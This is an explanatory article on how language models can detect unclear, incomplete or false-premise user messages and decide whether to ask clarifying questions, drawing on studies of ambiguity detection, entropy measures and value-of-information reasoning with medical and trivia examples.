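# Checking user input to language models through multi-turn dialogue

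## What a model can and cannot check by asking the user

Users' messages to a language model are often unclear, leave out a fact that matters, or reflect a false belief. The model can reply anyway, or it can spend a turn (one message by the user or the model) checking the message before answering. It can do this by asking a question, restating what it has understood, or correcting a claim.

Suppose a patient with chest pain asks a chatbot what their electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, shows, but doesn't attach it or give their age or medical history. A model that names a diagnosis has invented at least part of the case. *When and What to Ask* (Zhao, Fang and Cheng, 2026) uses a very similar example to introduce AskBench, a set of test conversations. The original question describes a 65-year-old man with diabetes, high blood pressure and acute chest pain,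 and refers to his ECG findings. The tested model gets a version that mentions only a patient, chest pain and an ECG. A separate list, hidden from the model, contains the details it would have to recover: the age, the history, the sudden onset and the ECG pattern.

### Three faults in a message

Unclear wording leaves open which task the user has in mind. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "help me work on this text", which could be a request for a translation or a summary. A missing detail is information that anyone would need to determine the right answer but that the message leaves out. For example, a user might clearly ask for a laptop recommendation but not state a budget. A false premise is an untrue claim that the message states or assumes. For example, a patient might write that their ECG was normal, so they can't have had a heart attack,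 and ask what else could cause the pain. The question is clear but rests on an error, because a normal ECG does not rule out a heart attack.

*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that ambiguity tends to be easier to see than a missing detail, because the competing readings are there in the text, while nothing in the text shows that a detail is missing. Users rarely know what the model lacks, and the model can fill the gap with an assumption and still sound confident. In a longer conversation, that assumption then shapes every later turn. The argument seems right about missing details but a little optimistic about ambiguous wording. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) mentions a user who asks about phones, meaning land lines, and gets an answer about cellphones. Few readers would have noticed that "phones" was ambiguous.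 In an experiment reported in *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026), models had to infer a person's goals from incomplete and conflicting information. They rarely asked anything unprompted, and when unsure they commonly added goals.

A message with a false premise can look better than most because it may not be missing any information. Zhao and colleagues create such messages by keeping every fact given in the original question and adding confident wrong claims, such as a faulty step of algebra. A model that checks only for missing information will not detect these errors.

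### Who can settle the doubt

Whether a model can check a doubt by asking the user depends on what the doubt is about. The type of fault alone doesn't determine the subject of the doubt, since a false premise may concern either the patient's own history or medicine.

Only the user can settle what they meant, and more research does not help. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) covers three deep research agents, which are systems that search many sources and write a report with citations. Given an underspecified query, such an agent may answer a broader or different question than the user intended, usually without warning that anything was missing. The report can then be useless to the user even if every citation is sound. It takes little effort for the model to prevent this by asking a clarifying question before it answers, to settle the meaning or get a missing detail, or by seeking confirmation,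 in which it restates its understanding and the user accepts or corrects it.

The user's circumstances are harder to check. Often nobody else in the conversation could know when the pain began or which pills the patient takes, and the user may report these things wrongly. Eze-Nliam, Cain and colleagues (2012), in *Discrepancies between the medical record and the reports of patients*, compared the records of 62 heart patients with questionnaires the patients filled in during the same hospital stay. They measured agreement with kappa, a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.94 for diabetes but only 0.31 for heart attack. Ten patients did not report a heart attack that their record listed, and nine reported one that their record lacked. For angina, a kind of chest pain, agreement was worse than chance, perhaps because doctors took the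 history on arrival and patients answered the questionnaire later, when treatment may have eased the pain.

These figures do not show that the record was right, and Eze-Nliam and colleagues say it is uncertain which source to treat as the standard. *Concordance between self-report and medical records of preventive healthcare delivery* compared the two sources at four Aboriginal community health services. Patients there were probably more accurate than the records about whether anyone had assessed their diet and physical activity, since staff may have failed to write it down. An emergency-department study cited in *The reliability of medical illness reporting in a randomized clinical trial* did treat existing records as the standard, and by that measure 71 of 114 patients (62%) gave accurate histories of major health problems. In practice, a model can rely more on a user's answer to "do you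 have diabetes?" than on the answer to "have you ever had a heart attack?" Where a document exists, the model should ask for it, because a patient's memory of what somebody said about an ECG is a poor substitute for the trace.

A user's confirmation cannot settle a fact about the world. If a patient confirms that they meant a normal ECG rules out a heart attack, the model learns what the patient believes, but not whether it is true. Only outside evidence can settle that, whether from a clinical guideline, a search, or reliable knowledge the model already has. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) contains a prompt for clinical requests that separates these tasks. It instructs the model to ask focused questions when missing information could change the answer and never to invent facts about the patient. A separate instruction is to check the premises of the request and flag consequential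 errors.

### Which hallucinations a question can prevent

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. Kalai and colleagues define hallucinations more narrowly, as plausible falsehoods, but unsupported statements also matter for checking. If a model claims to read a diagnosis from an ECG that nobody supplied, the diagnosis is a hallucination even if it is correct.

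A model can make a false statement because it guessed at a detail the user left out, or because its knowledge is wrong or missing. Kalai and colleagues asked a leading open-source model for Adam Kalai's birthday, told it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts. The request was clear and complete, so a clarifying question would not have improved it. They prove that a model's rate of false output is at least about twice its error rate when the same model is used to classify statements as valid or false, minus two corrections that are usually small. Birthdays follow no pattern that a model could learn, so it classifies them badly unless it has seen them often. If 20% of the birthdays in the pretraining text appear there exactly once, the model should be expected to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday questions after pretraining. Dialogue can't fix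 this cause of error unless the user has the evidence and can paste it in.

The same theory does not cover the land-line case, because Kalai and colleagues define an error by the prompt and the response alone, and whether "phones" meant land lines depends on something outside both. The errors their theory explains therefore hardly overlap with the errors a clarifying question prevents.

The preventable share in real use is hard to estimate, but a randomised study of medical advice gives an idea of its size. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave ten written medical scenarios to 1,298 people in the UK, some of whom consulted one of three older models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). When the models received the full scenario directly, they named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. In conversation with participants,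 they named one in 66% to 73%. The participants' own final answers contained one in fewer than 34.5%. Better questions could address only the drop between the first two figures, about 18 to 32 points depending on the model, and probably not all of it, since the models also misread some messages. The remaining loss came after a model had already mentioned a relevant condition. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the opening message gave only part of the needed information, and the user added symptoms later in only 7 of those 16.

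### Why models answer at once

Most tests of language models treat the question as complete and grade the reply as right or wrong, so a request for clarification scores zero. A guess with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average, and any guess that might be right scores better on average than asking. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks grade this way and give no credit for "I don't know". *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work, argues that this kind of grading encourages models to hallucinate.

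One proposal is to state a confidence threshold *t* in the instructions and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. With *t* at 0.9, a mistake loses nine points. A model with probability *p* of being right then expects *p* − (1 − *p*)·*t*/(1 − *t*) points, which is above zero, the score for abstaining, exactly when *p* exceeds *t*. This makes abstention, declining to answer because the evidence does not support an answer, the better choice for an unsure model. The scoring does less to encourage clarifying questions, because nobody can reply in a one-turn test and so a model cannot earn the point by asking.

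A model can also often guess the right answer when it lacks information. Huang and colleagues gave one mid-sized model a set of multiple-choice clinical cases with most of the patient's information withheld and did not let it ask questions. It answered 58% to 69% of the cases correctly, compared with 86% to 91% when it had full information. A test that measures only final accuracy would count the lucky guesses as successes without showing that the model lacked the facts.

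Training can also discourage models from asking questions. After the first stage, developers commonly adjust a model with preference data, which are judgements of which of two replies is better. A judge who sees only a single turn compares an answer with a clarifying question, without seeing whether the question leads to a better answer. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, included the following turn in the judgement, and the resulting models performed better than models they had trained on single-turn labels. Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, had already found that training on the preference data of the time made models clarify and acknowledge less.

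Language models rarely ask users for missing information. Zhang and colleagues estimate that over half of 5,000 real queries to a commercial assistant lacked critical information. When they gave deliberately vague queries to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which newer models have since overtaken, the models asked a question between 1.6% and 10.8% of the time. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to training rather than a lack of ability, and point out that one encouraging instruction raised the rate of a smaller model, Qwen3.5-27B, from 2% to 47% on the vaguest queries. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the same instruction made the model ask on 43% of queries that were already complete. The model asked more often but was hardly better at telling when a question was needed.

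Clarification rates in logs of real conversations also need cautious interpretation. Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, found that chatbots clarified in 2% of their turns and users in 6%, but human assistants in a comparison set of booking-style dialogues also clarified in only 2% of theirs. Chatbots and human assistants differed more in how often they supplied more than the user had reasonably asked for, which chatbots did in 45% of turns and human assistants in 5%. By covering several possible questions at once, a chatbot can avoid asking which one the user meant.

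### Common ground

People solve this problem so routinely that they seldom notice it. In *Grounding in Communication*, Clark and Brennan (1991) call the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that two speakers share their common ground, and they call adding to it grounding. In one exchange they recorded, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She says "have a car?", he says "yeah", and she says "no". On their account, Alan had only presented his question when he finished the sentence, and it became part of the conversation when Barbara showed that she had understood it to a standard "sufficient for current purposes". Speakers look for positive signs of understanding, and a fitting answer is one of the best. That sign is misleading with a language model, because the model answers fluently whether or not it has the right reading. Clark and Brennan also observe that speakers try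 to limit the effort they and their listeners make together, so they often say something rough and let the listener help repair it. People who send a chatbot a terse message are speaking normally and expect the same help.

But grounding only establishes that two people understand each other, which they can do even when what one of them says is false. *Contributing to Discourse* (Clark and Schaefer, 1989) quotes the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's view that presuppositions are what a speaker already takes to be common ground. If a model tells the patient what else can cause chest pain without addressing the remark about the normal ECG, it lets the error into the common ground.

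### The steps of a checking dialogue

A checking dialogue runs through the following steps, and may go round more than once before the answer.

1. Notice. The model recognises that the message is unclear, lacks a detail or contains a false premise. Here, there is no trace.
2. Decide. It judges whether the fault is worth a turn, which depends on the value of information: how much better the expected outcome becomes if it asks first.
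3. Ask or correct. It asks the patient about meaning and circumstances. It corrects a false claim about medicine, with evidence, which models often fail to do.
4. Weigh the reply. The patient may misremember, or may insist on something untrue. AskBench hardly tests this step, because its user simulator, a language model that plays the user, has the correct details and hands them over on request.
5. Revise. The model drops any reading that the patient has ruled out, along with whatever it had built on that reading.
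6. Answer. If the trace never arrives, it abstains from reading it and says what it can on the facts it has.

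## Detecting an unclear or incomplete request

The simplest way to find out whether a question has several readings is to ask the model. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested this on ten models, all now old, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It used 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, a collection of real Google searches annotated with their different readings and the answer to each. Most of the models recognised ambiguous questions fairly well, often 60% to 80% of the time, but they also called many clear questions ambiguous. GPT-4 instead tended to call questions clear, and caught only 15% to 27% of the ambiguous ones. When the same models were told to answer the questions, even those that asked for clarification most often did so only about 5% of the time. Adding retrieved Wikipedia passages lowered this rate further, although a passage that answers one reading is no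 evidence that the user meant that reading.

Most detection methods therefore run the same message through the model several times and measure how much the outputs differ, rather than relying on the model's verdict. But outputs can differ for more than one reason.

### What the user means and what the model knows

*Clarify When Necessary* (Zhang and Choi, 2025) gives the example "Who won the US Open?" Even a model that knows every winner can't tell whether the user means the women's or the men's champion, but the user can settle it with a short answer. The earlier question about Adam Kalai's birthday is clear, but the model is unsure of the date, so it needs to look it up or abstain.

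Researchers usually call uncertainty about the input aleatoric and uncertainty from missing knowledge epistemic. These terms fit dialogue badly. *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes aleatoric uncertainty as irreducible however well the model learns, and gives the example "Who is the president of this country?". But a model can reduce that uncertainty if it can ask which country the user means. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) cites an argument that the two definitions contradict each other in interactive use, and instead distinguishes input ambiguity, knowledge gaps and the randomness of sampling.

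Dividing uncertainty by what would reduce it is more useful for deciding what to do. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (Vashurin, Seleznyov et al., 2026) splits the expected error of an answer into three parts. Clarification reduces the part that comes from not knowing the user's intent, and a better model reduces the part that comes from poor knowledge. The third part comes from outcomes that remain random even when the question is clear, such as a future coin toss. Neither remedy reduces this part, so the model can only abstain.

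### Measuring the spread

To measure uncertainty about the user's meaning, a system can go through four steps.

1. Sample. The model writes several interpretations of the message, say ten, with enough randomness in the sampling for them to differ.
2. Group. A language model, or a smaller model trained to judge whether one sentence implies another, puts interpretations with the same meaning together.
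3. Count. Each group's share of the samples, *p*, serves as an estimate of how likely that reading is.
4. Compute the entropy, a measure of how evenly the samples spread over the groups:

*H* = −(*p*₁ log₂ *p*₁ + *p*₂ log₂ *p*₂ + … )

If the ten samples split 5/5 between two readings, *H* = −(0.5 × log₂ 0.5 + 0.5 × log₂ 0.5) = 1 bit. If they split 9/1, *H* = −(0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1) = 0.137 + 0.332, or about 0.47 bits. If all ten have the same reading, *H* = 0. If the system skipped the grouping, ten different wordings of a single reading would count as ten readings and score 3.32 bits, the maximum for ten samples.

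A message with two possible readings has an entropy of 1 bit if they are equally likely, and about 0.47 bits if the split is 90% to 10%. A yes-or-no label for ambiguity would not distinguish these cases. The difference matters because people often leave out what a listener can infer. Zhang and Choi point out that "She's from Boston" rarely means Boston, Georgia. A system would normally have more reason to ask for clarification at 1 bit than at 0.47, and the right threshold depends on the drawbacks of asking.

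### Why scattered answers mislead

Many systems sample answers rather than interpretations because the model already produces answers. Suppose that ten answers to the US Open question name Coco Gauff five times and Novak Djokovic five times, and that ten answers to the birthday question split evenly between two dates. Both sets have an entropy of 1 bit, but only the first calls for a clarifying question. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) points out that a system that treats variation among answers as a sign of error will also mark correct answers to ambiguous questions as unreliable.

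Hou and colleagues separate the two causes by having a model write several clarifications of the question, such as "this refers to the women's singles". They add each one to the question, sample answers again, and use this identity:

entropy of all answers = mutual information between answer and clarification + average entropy of the answers once clarified

Mutual information measures how much the clarification reduces uncertainty about the answer. In the tennis case, all the answers agree once the event is specified, so the average entropy after clarification is zero and the whole bit comes from ambiguity. Telling the model which Adam Kalai the user means still leaves the dates split 5/5, so the whole bit remains and none of it comes from ambiguity.

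Vashurin and colleagues tested how much this separation matters on 1,971 AmbigQA questions, using three groups of fairly small models. They report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen ambiguous question scores higher than a randomly chosen clear one, so 0.5 is guessing. Without clarifications, the entropy of the answers, which measures how scattered they are, scored 0.49 to 0.50, no better than guessing. The part of the uncertainty that clarification would remove scored 0.60 to 0.67. On the clear questions, answer entropy did predict whether the model's answer was wrong, with an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.84.

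The result was different when the model had a passage to read. Vashurin and colleagues deleted the key information from 1,000 passages and compared them with the originals. Plain answer entropy identified the incomplete passages with an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.78, nearly as well as the clarification-based score. This is probably because a model can normally find the answer in an intact passage, so its answers vary mainly when the key information is missing.

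Answers can also agree when the readings differ. Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026) note in *From Answers to Interpretations* that a model with information about only one reading may give the same answer under all of them, which hides the ambiguity. Sometimes the readings really do share an answer. For example, the tallest building in the world may be the same whether the user means the highest tip or the highest occupied floor, but a follow-up question might depend on which they meant. Conversely, rewording a clear question can change the model's answer and make the question look ambiguous.

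Nahum and colleagues therefore compute entropy over the grouped clarifications alone, without sampling answers. Across three datasets of text questions, questions about images, and database requests, the best version of their method had an average AUROC of 0.633, against 0.609 for the best method that also sampled answers, and it generated 4 to 26 times fewer output tokens. Their reasoning gets stronger support than this small gain from another test, in which they kept the questions and clarifications fixed and had a smaller model write the answers. The answer-based methods became up to 4.2 points worse at detecting ambiguity in AmbigQA, even though the questions were just as ambiguous.

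Entropy of either kind is zero if every sample makes the same assumption, which can easily happen when a detail is missing. If a patient mentions an ECG without attaching it, all ten samples may assume a textbook heart attack. *CLAIM* (2026) therefore combines an entropy threshold with a separate reasoning model that checks whether the message lacks critical information. When the two disagree, another model decides. The extra check can catch requests that entropy misses, but it again relies on a model's judgment of a message, and Su and Cardie found such judgments unreliable.

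### Simulating the user's reply

Zhang and Choi want a score that is high when asking the user a question would turn a wrong answer into a right one, not whenever a request is ambiguous. For that to happen, the user's intent must be unclear and the model must be able to answer correctly once it is clear. When GPT-3 received a clarification for every ambiguous question in their test, its accuracy rose from 51.8% to 61.8%, which left more than a third of its answers wrong.

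Intent-Sim has the model write one clarifying question and then sample ten replies to it, playing the user. A smaller model groups replies that mean the same thing, and the entropy of the groups is the score. In an example with five replies, the sentence to translate is "There, on the trunk", and the model asks what type of trunk the user means. Three replies describe the back of a car and two describe a storage chest, for a score of 0.97 bits. When the request is "How many Grammy Awards does Whitney Houston have?", the model asks whether the user means awards won or nominations. One reply in five chooses nominations, for a score of 0.72 bits, though few people would find the original question unclear. The second reading seems to come from the clarifying question itself, which is a risk for any method that must write a clarifying question before determining whether one is needed.

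Zhang and Choi compared Intent-Sim with three other scores on question answering, translation, and judging whether one sentence follows from another. To test only the decision to ask, they supplied good clarifying questions and matching replies themselves. Intent-Sim had the best AUROC in four of six combinations of model and task, but its scores ranged only from 0.50 to 0.63. With GPT-3 on question answering, it scored 0.628, against 0.625 for the entropy of plain answers. When the system could ask about 30% of the questions, both methods captured 49% of the improvement available from asking about all of them, compared with 30% for random choice. Both are useful, but their similar results give little reason to simulate users for this task. Intent-Sim had a clearer advantage on the sentence-pair task, where it scored 0.531 against 0.467 for answer entropy with the smaller Llama 2 model, although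 0.531 is barely above chance.

### Letting the model read its own samples

Entropy reduces ten responses to one number and discards their wording, which often shows why they differ. If some responses begin "in the US" and others "in Canada", the question probably didn't specify the country. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2026) presents Belief-Augmented Generation, a method that keeps the full text. It samples ten responses to the user's question, then puts them in a new prompt together with the question. The prompt instructs the model to answer if the responses largely agree, ask a clarifying question if they address different readings, and abstain if they contradict each other on the facts. The method needs no training. When Baan and colleagues asked for short responses to save tokens, they lost much of the wording that shows why responses differ.

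The study tested six models, from the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 to Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 1,832 AmbigQA questions. Another copy of Gemini simulated the user. It had the intended reading of each question and could answer "I don't know" when a model asked something off topic. Without the method, the models asked a clarifying question or abstained on only 3% of questions.

With the best of three prompts for each model, accuracy rose by 12.4 percentage points on average. It rose by 18.5 points when the model also sampled again after the user's reply and could then answer or abstain. These figures exclude questions on which the model abstained, so part of the gain comes from dropping hard questions. The improvement came mainly from abstention for the two Qwen3 models, while the three actions contributed more evenly for Gemini.

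The method was much better at identifying what a model didn't know than what the user had left unclear. Without any help, Qwen3-14B correctly answered 68.5% of the questions it later chose to answer directly and 12.2% of those on which it later chose to abstain. But across the six models, 55% to 64% of the questions they chose to clarify were ambiguous, compared with 52% to 55% of those they answered directly. For four of the six models, the share of ambiguous questions among those chosen for clarification was higher when the model had only the instructions and no samples. Gemini's share, for example, was 77% without the samples and 64% with them. Reading the samples may have made it harder for the models to tell ambiguous questions from difficult ones.

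The models' own errors also led them to treat clear requests as ambiguous. When the samples gave different actors for the same film role, a model sometimes treated the disagreement as a sign of several adaptations and asked which one the user meant, although only one existed. Asking is still better than giving one of the wrong names, but the question falsely implies that there are other adaptations.

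### Readings the model doesn't know

A question can have several valid readings without being ambiguous to a particular model. "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" has the answer Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one, but a model may have information about only one of the films. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) counts a question as ambiguous for a model only if the model can answer it correctly under at least two readings. By that standard, most earlier detectors, including Intent-Sim, performed close to chance on models up to GPT-5.5. Belief-Augmented Generation chose between answering, asking for clarification and abstaining hardly better than a system that always took the same action.

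The paper's method, CircleClar, has the model list every plausible answer, write a clarified question for each, and then answer each question several times. It keeps an answer only if the model reliably returns to it. If no answers remain, the model abstains; if one remains, it gives that answer; and if several remain, it asks the user to clarify. CircleClar gave the best results overall, and its check removes many made-up answers, especially with smaller models.

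However, the rule for a single surviving answer is poorly suited to checking what a user meant. A model that can answer only for the 2016 film would name Scarlett Johansson to someone asking about the 1967 film. If it could recognise that there were two films, it would do better to ask which one the user meant, and then search for the answer or abstain. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their measure leaves out readings that a model can recognise but not answer.

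### Turning uncertainty into a question

In open conversation, nobody can say for certain when a clarifying question was needed. *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty* (Ali, Sieker and colleagues, 2026) uses a game where this is easier to judge. A person sees three grids of nine coloured squares and describes one, for example "middle square is dark purple". A listener must then pick the right grid, which humans do 92% of the time. Ali and colleagues gave the descriptions from about 500 rounds to three models that accept images. They took five samples per round and measured confidence as the share that agreed with the majority. In a separate run, they told the models to ask a question whenever they were uncertain.

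| Model | Correct without asking | Confidence | Rounds with a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 91% | 99% | 13% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 77% | 91% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 53% | 88% | almost none |

The smallest model was wrong almost half the time, yet its samples nearly always agreed, so a system that relied on disagreement among samples would have missed most of its errors. GPT-5-mini asked more often when the grids looked alike (17% of rounds) than when they were easy to tell apart (6%). It also asked in rounds it found harder. Without asking, it had got 71% of those rounds right, compared with 91% overall. But its samples had agreed 96% of the time even on those rounds, so its questions were more closely related to the difficulty of the task than to disagreement among its samples. Qwen2.5-VL-72B asked about as often on easy rounds as on hard ones.

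One of the researchers read all 116 questions from Qwen2.5-VL-72B and judged that only 42% were relevant to the task. In a typical poor question, the model asked which grid the speaker meant, which amounts to asking for the answer. The same researcher then replied to every question, rewording the description when the question was unhelpful. On these rounds, the model's accuracy fell from 78% to 74%, while its confidence rose from 87% to 90%.

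## Deciding whether to ask, and which question

Once a model has detected a second reading of a request or a missing detail, it has to judge whether a question would help enough to justify the user's trouble. A method from decision theory, dating from the 1960s, compares the expected result of the best response after the user replies with that of the best response available now. The difference is called the value of information, and the model should ask if this value outweighs the trouble of answering.

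### What a question is worth

Suppose a user asks who won the US Open, and the model can correctly name both singles champions. It assigns a probability of 0.7 to the user meaning the women's event and 0.3 to the men's. A right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores 0, and asking a question subtracts 0.1 for the user's time and patience.

- If the model answers now, it names the women's champion and can expect 0.7.
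- If it asks and the reply is always right, it can expect 1 − 0.1 = 0.9.
- If it asks and the reply is right 75% of the time, it can expect 0.75 − 0.1 = 0.65.

The model should ask a user only if the user's replies are right more than 80% of the time. At 80%, asking and not asking work equally well.

Expensive mistakes change this. If a wrong answer costs 5, answering now yields 0.7 − 0.3 × 5 = −0.8, while asking yields 0.75 − 0.25 × 5 − 0.1 = −0.6, even with the unreliable reply. In general, let *p* be the probability of the likelier reading, *r* the chance that the reply is right, *L* the cost of a wrong answer and *c* the cost of the question. If the model goes along with the reply, asking beats answering by

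(*r* − *p*)(1 + *L*) − *c*

Here *r* is only 0.05 above *p*, so asking pays only if *L* is greater than 1.

Abstaining scores zero, which is better than either −0.8 or −0.6. The model can do slightly better than zero by asking and then answering only if the reply names the more likely reading. The user will say "women's" 60% of the time, and that reply will be right with probability 0.875, so answering is then worth 0.875 − 0.125 × 5 = 0.25. If the user says "men's", the probability that they mean it is only 0.56, so the model should abstain. This plan yields 0.6 × 0.25 − 0.1 = 0.05.

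A user will rarely be wrong about which event they meant, but people do get simple factual questions wrong. In *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems* (Zou, Kanoulas and Liu, 2020), people read about a product and then answered yes-or-no questions about it from memory. Between 73% and 78% of the replies agreed with the product's description, and almost 10% were "not sure". An unsure reply does less harm than a wrong one because the model can fall back on its first estimate, so "I don't know" should be an easy reply to give. If 75% of replies are right, 10% are unsure and 15% are wrong, and the first estimate is right 70% of the time, the model ends up right 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 82% of the time. Asking then yields 0.72, a little more than answering at once, even when mistakes carry no penalty.

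### Choosing between questions

*Learning to Ask Good Questions* (Rao and Daumé, 2018) uses the same idea to choose which question to ask. In its example, someone on a forum for the Ubuntu operating system wants help configuring environment variables. Another user could usefully ask which version of Ubuntu they have. Knowing the make of their wifi card wouldn't help. Asking whether they have one exact combination of version, kernel and processor type wouldn't help much either, because the likely reply is "no" or "I don't know".

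Rao and Daumé score a question *q* by averaging over the answers *a* that it might get:

value of *q* = sum over all *a* of P(*a* | *q*) × U(*a*)

P is the probability of that answer, and U measures how complete the post would be with the answer added. The wifi question scores badly on U. The over-specific question scores badly because its useful answer, "yes", is unlikely.

To get candidates, their system finds ten similar posts and takes the questions people asked there, along with the replies. Two neural networks, trained on about 62,000 posts, estimate P and U. Technical experts judged the candidates for 500 posts. An expert had called the system's top choice the best in 27.7% of cases, against 25.2% for a comparable network without the averaging and 17.5% for random choice. When Rao and Daumé removed the question actually asked on each post from the candidates, the differences between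 the neural networks were no longer statistically significant. The formula is sound, but these results are weak evidence that it improves the choice.

The experts also disagreed about which question was best, with a kappa of only 0.15. Agreement rose to 0.87 when one expert's favourite only had to be acceptable to the other, so a model probably doesn't need to find the best question as long as it avoids the useless ones.

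*Proactive Service Agents* (2026) gives a simple test for whether to ask a question. A question has no positive information value if no answer would change the system's beliefs, its permissions, or the quality of its options. For example, if a patient has sudden, severe chest pain and the model would advise calling an ambulance whatever they said about their diet, it should give that advice first. Measures of uncertainty don't capture this, because a reply can remove a lot of entropy (the spread over possible readings) without changing what the model should say.

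### Estimating the value in a conversation

In practice, a model has to estimate all these probabilities itself. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) have the model list what the user might want and assign each possibility a probability. The model simulates the replies to every candidate question and re-estimates the probabilities after each reply. It asks the question with the highest value after subtracting a penalty for asking, and repeats the process until no question's value exceeds its penalty.

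Dong and colleagues tested the method on a guessing game that mixed animals, worth 1 point each, with medical diagnoses, worth 10. With a penalty of 0.05 per question, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 5.01 using the method, compared with 3.65 for the best alternative, which always asked five questions. At 0.10, the method scored 1.38 and the best alternative scored 2.28. At 0.20, the method scored −0.96, although never asking would have scored zero. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the method, because the researchers picked the best settings for the alternatives separately at each penalty. Still, a method that takes the penalty into account shouldn't do worse than never asking. Poor probability estimates may be part of the reason, since the models' confidence matched their accuracy reasonably well for animals but less well for diagnoses, where most of the points were.

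A model can also learn from a correction after it has answered. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) takes this into account when calculating whether to ask. In one test, a simulated user with an ambiguous question either had to accept the first answer or could correct it. When corrections were possible, a small Llama model using the paper's method asked fewer questions, and the total number of questions and corrections also fell. With every other method, the total rose.

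The US Open example shows when answering first is better than asking. Suppose the user notices every mistake and each correction carries a penalty of *k*. Answering first then yields 0.7 + 0.3 × (1 − *k*), which beats the 0.9 from asking a reliable user as long as the penalty for a correction is less than about three times the penalty for a question. If the two penalties are equal, answering first is better only if the user notices at least about three-quarters of the mistakes. A tennis fan will notice the wrong champion, but a patient may not realise that the model assumed they had no history of diabetes.

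Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also compared their method with methods that keep asking until the uncertainty is low enough. The answers were about equally good, but GPT-5.4-mini asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions with the uncertainty-based methods. In a second test, the model planned cooking tasks for a user with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. Given examples of other users, it satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences, about 6 percentage points more than a system that always asked.

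Simply giving a model more time to think did not have the same effect. When GPT-5.4-mini reasoned for itself about whether to ask, it asked very few questions at any reasoning effort above "low". Nguyen-Hien and colleagues think it spent the extra reasoning on writing a better answer instead of considering whether it had understood the user's question.

### Forms of check

A model that decides to check can do so in several ways, and some of them don't take up an extra turn.

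| Form | Example | When it works well | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open question | "Which US Open do you mean?" | The model can't list all the readings | The user may not know which detail matters |
| Choice between readings | "The men's or the women's singles?" | There are a few known readings | The list may leave out the right one |
| Explicit confirmation | "You mean the women's singles, is that right?" | One reading is likely and mistakes are expensive | A "no" may leave several readings |
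| Implicit confirmation | "Which year's women's final do you mean?" | One reading is very likely and the model needs another detail anyway | The user may answer the new question and miss the error |
| Stated assumption | "If you mean the 2023 women's singles, Coco Gauff won." | Mistakes are cheap and easy to see | The user may skip over the assumption |

The US Open is also a golf tournament. A golf fan can say so in reply to the open question, but the choice between men's and women's singles leaves them out. The model can fix this by adding "or something else?" to the list. Open questions, however, can be too vague. *Clarifying the Path to User Satisfaction* (2024), a study of clarifying questions in search, reports that specific questions work better than generic ones, and that short, ambiguous queries benefit most from clarification.

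When there are more than two readings, asking the user to confirm one gets less information than asking them to choose from all of them. Suppose the probabilities are 0.5 for women's tennis, 0.3 for men's tennis and 0.2 for golf. If the model lists all three and the user picks one, it will always be right. If it only asks the user to confirm women's tennis, half the users will say "no". If it then guesses men's tennis without asking again, it will be right for 60% of those users, which makes it right for 80% of users overall. Rao and Daumé's over-specific Ubuntu question is an extreme case, since it asks the user to confirm something that is probably false.

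The distinction between explicit and implicit confirmation comes from spoken dialogue systems, such as telephone lines for booking train tickets. Speech recognisers often made errors, so the system had to check what the caller had said. An explicit confirmation, such as "You want to go to Leeds, is that right?", was safe but slow when the system had to check the destination, date and time separately. An implicit confirmation, such as "What time do you want to leave for Leeds?", saved a turn. But if the caller had said "Leicester", they had to correct the destination instead of answering the question, which could confuse some callers. A common solution was to use the recogniser's confidence score. The system accepted the input if the score was high, confirmed it implicitly if the score was middling, and confirmed it explicitly or asked the caller to repeat it if the score was low.

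Designers can't simply copy this rule for language models, because it relies on a confidence score that drops when the system has misunderstood. The smallest model in Ali and colleagues' picture game was often wrong even though its samples nearly always agreed. For a model like that, it is safer to choose the form of confirmation by how much harm a mistake would do. An implicit confirmation is enough for a restaurant suggestion, but before calculating a drug dose, the model should state the patient's weight and wait for a "yes".

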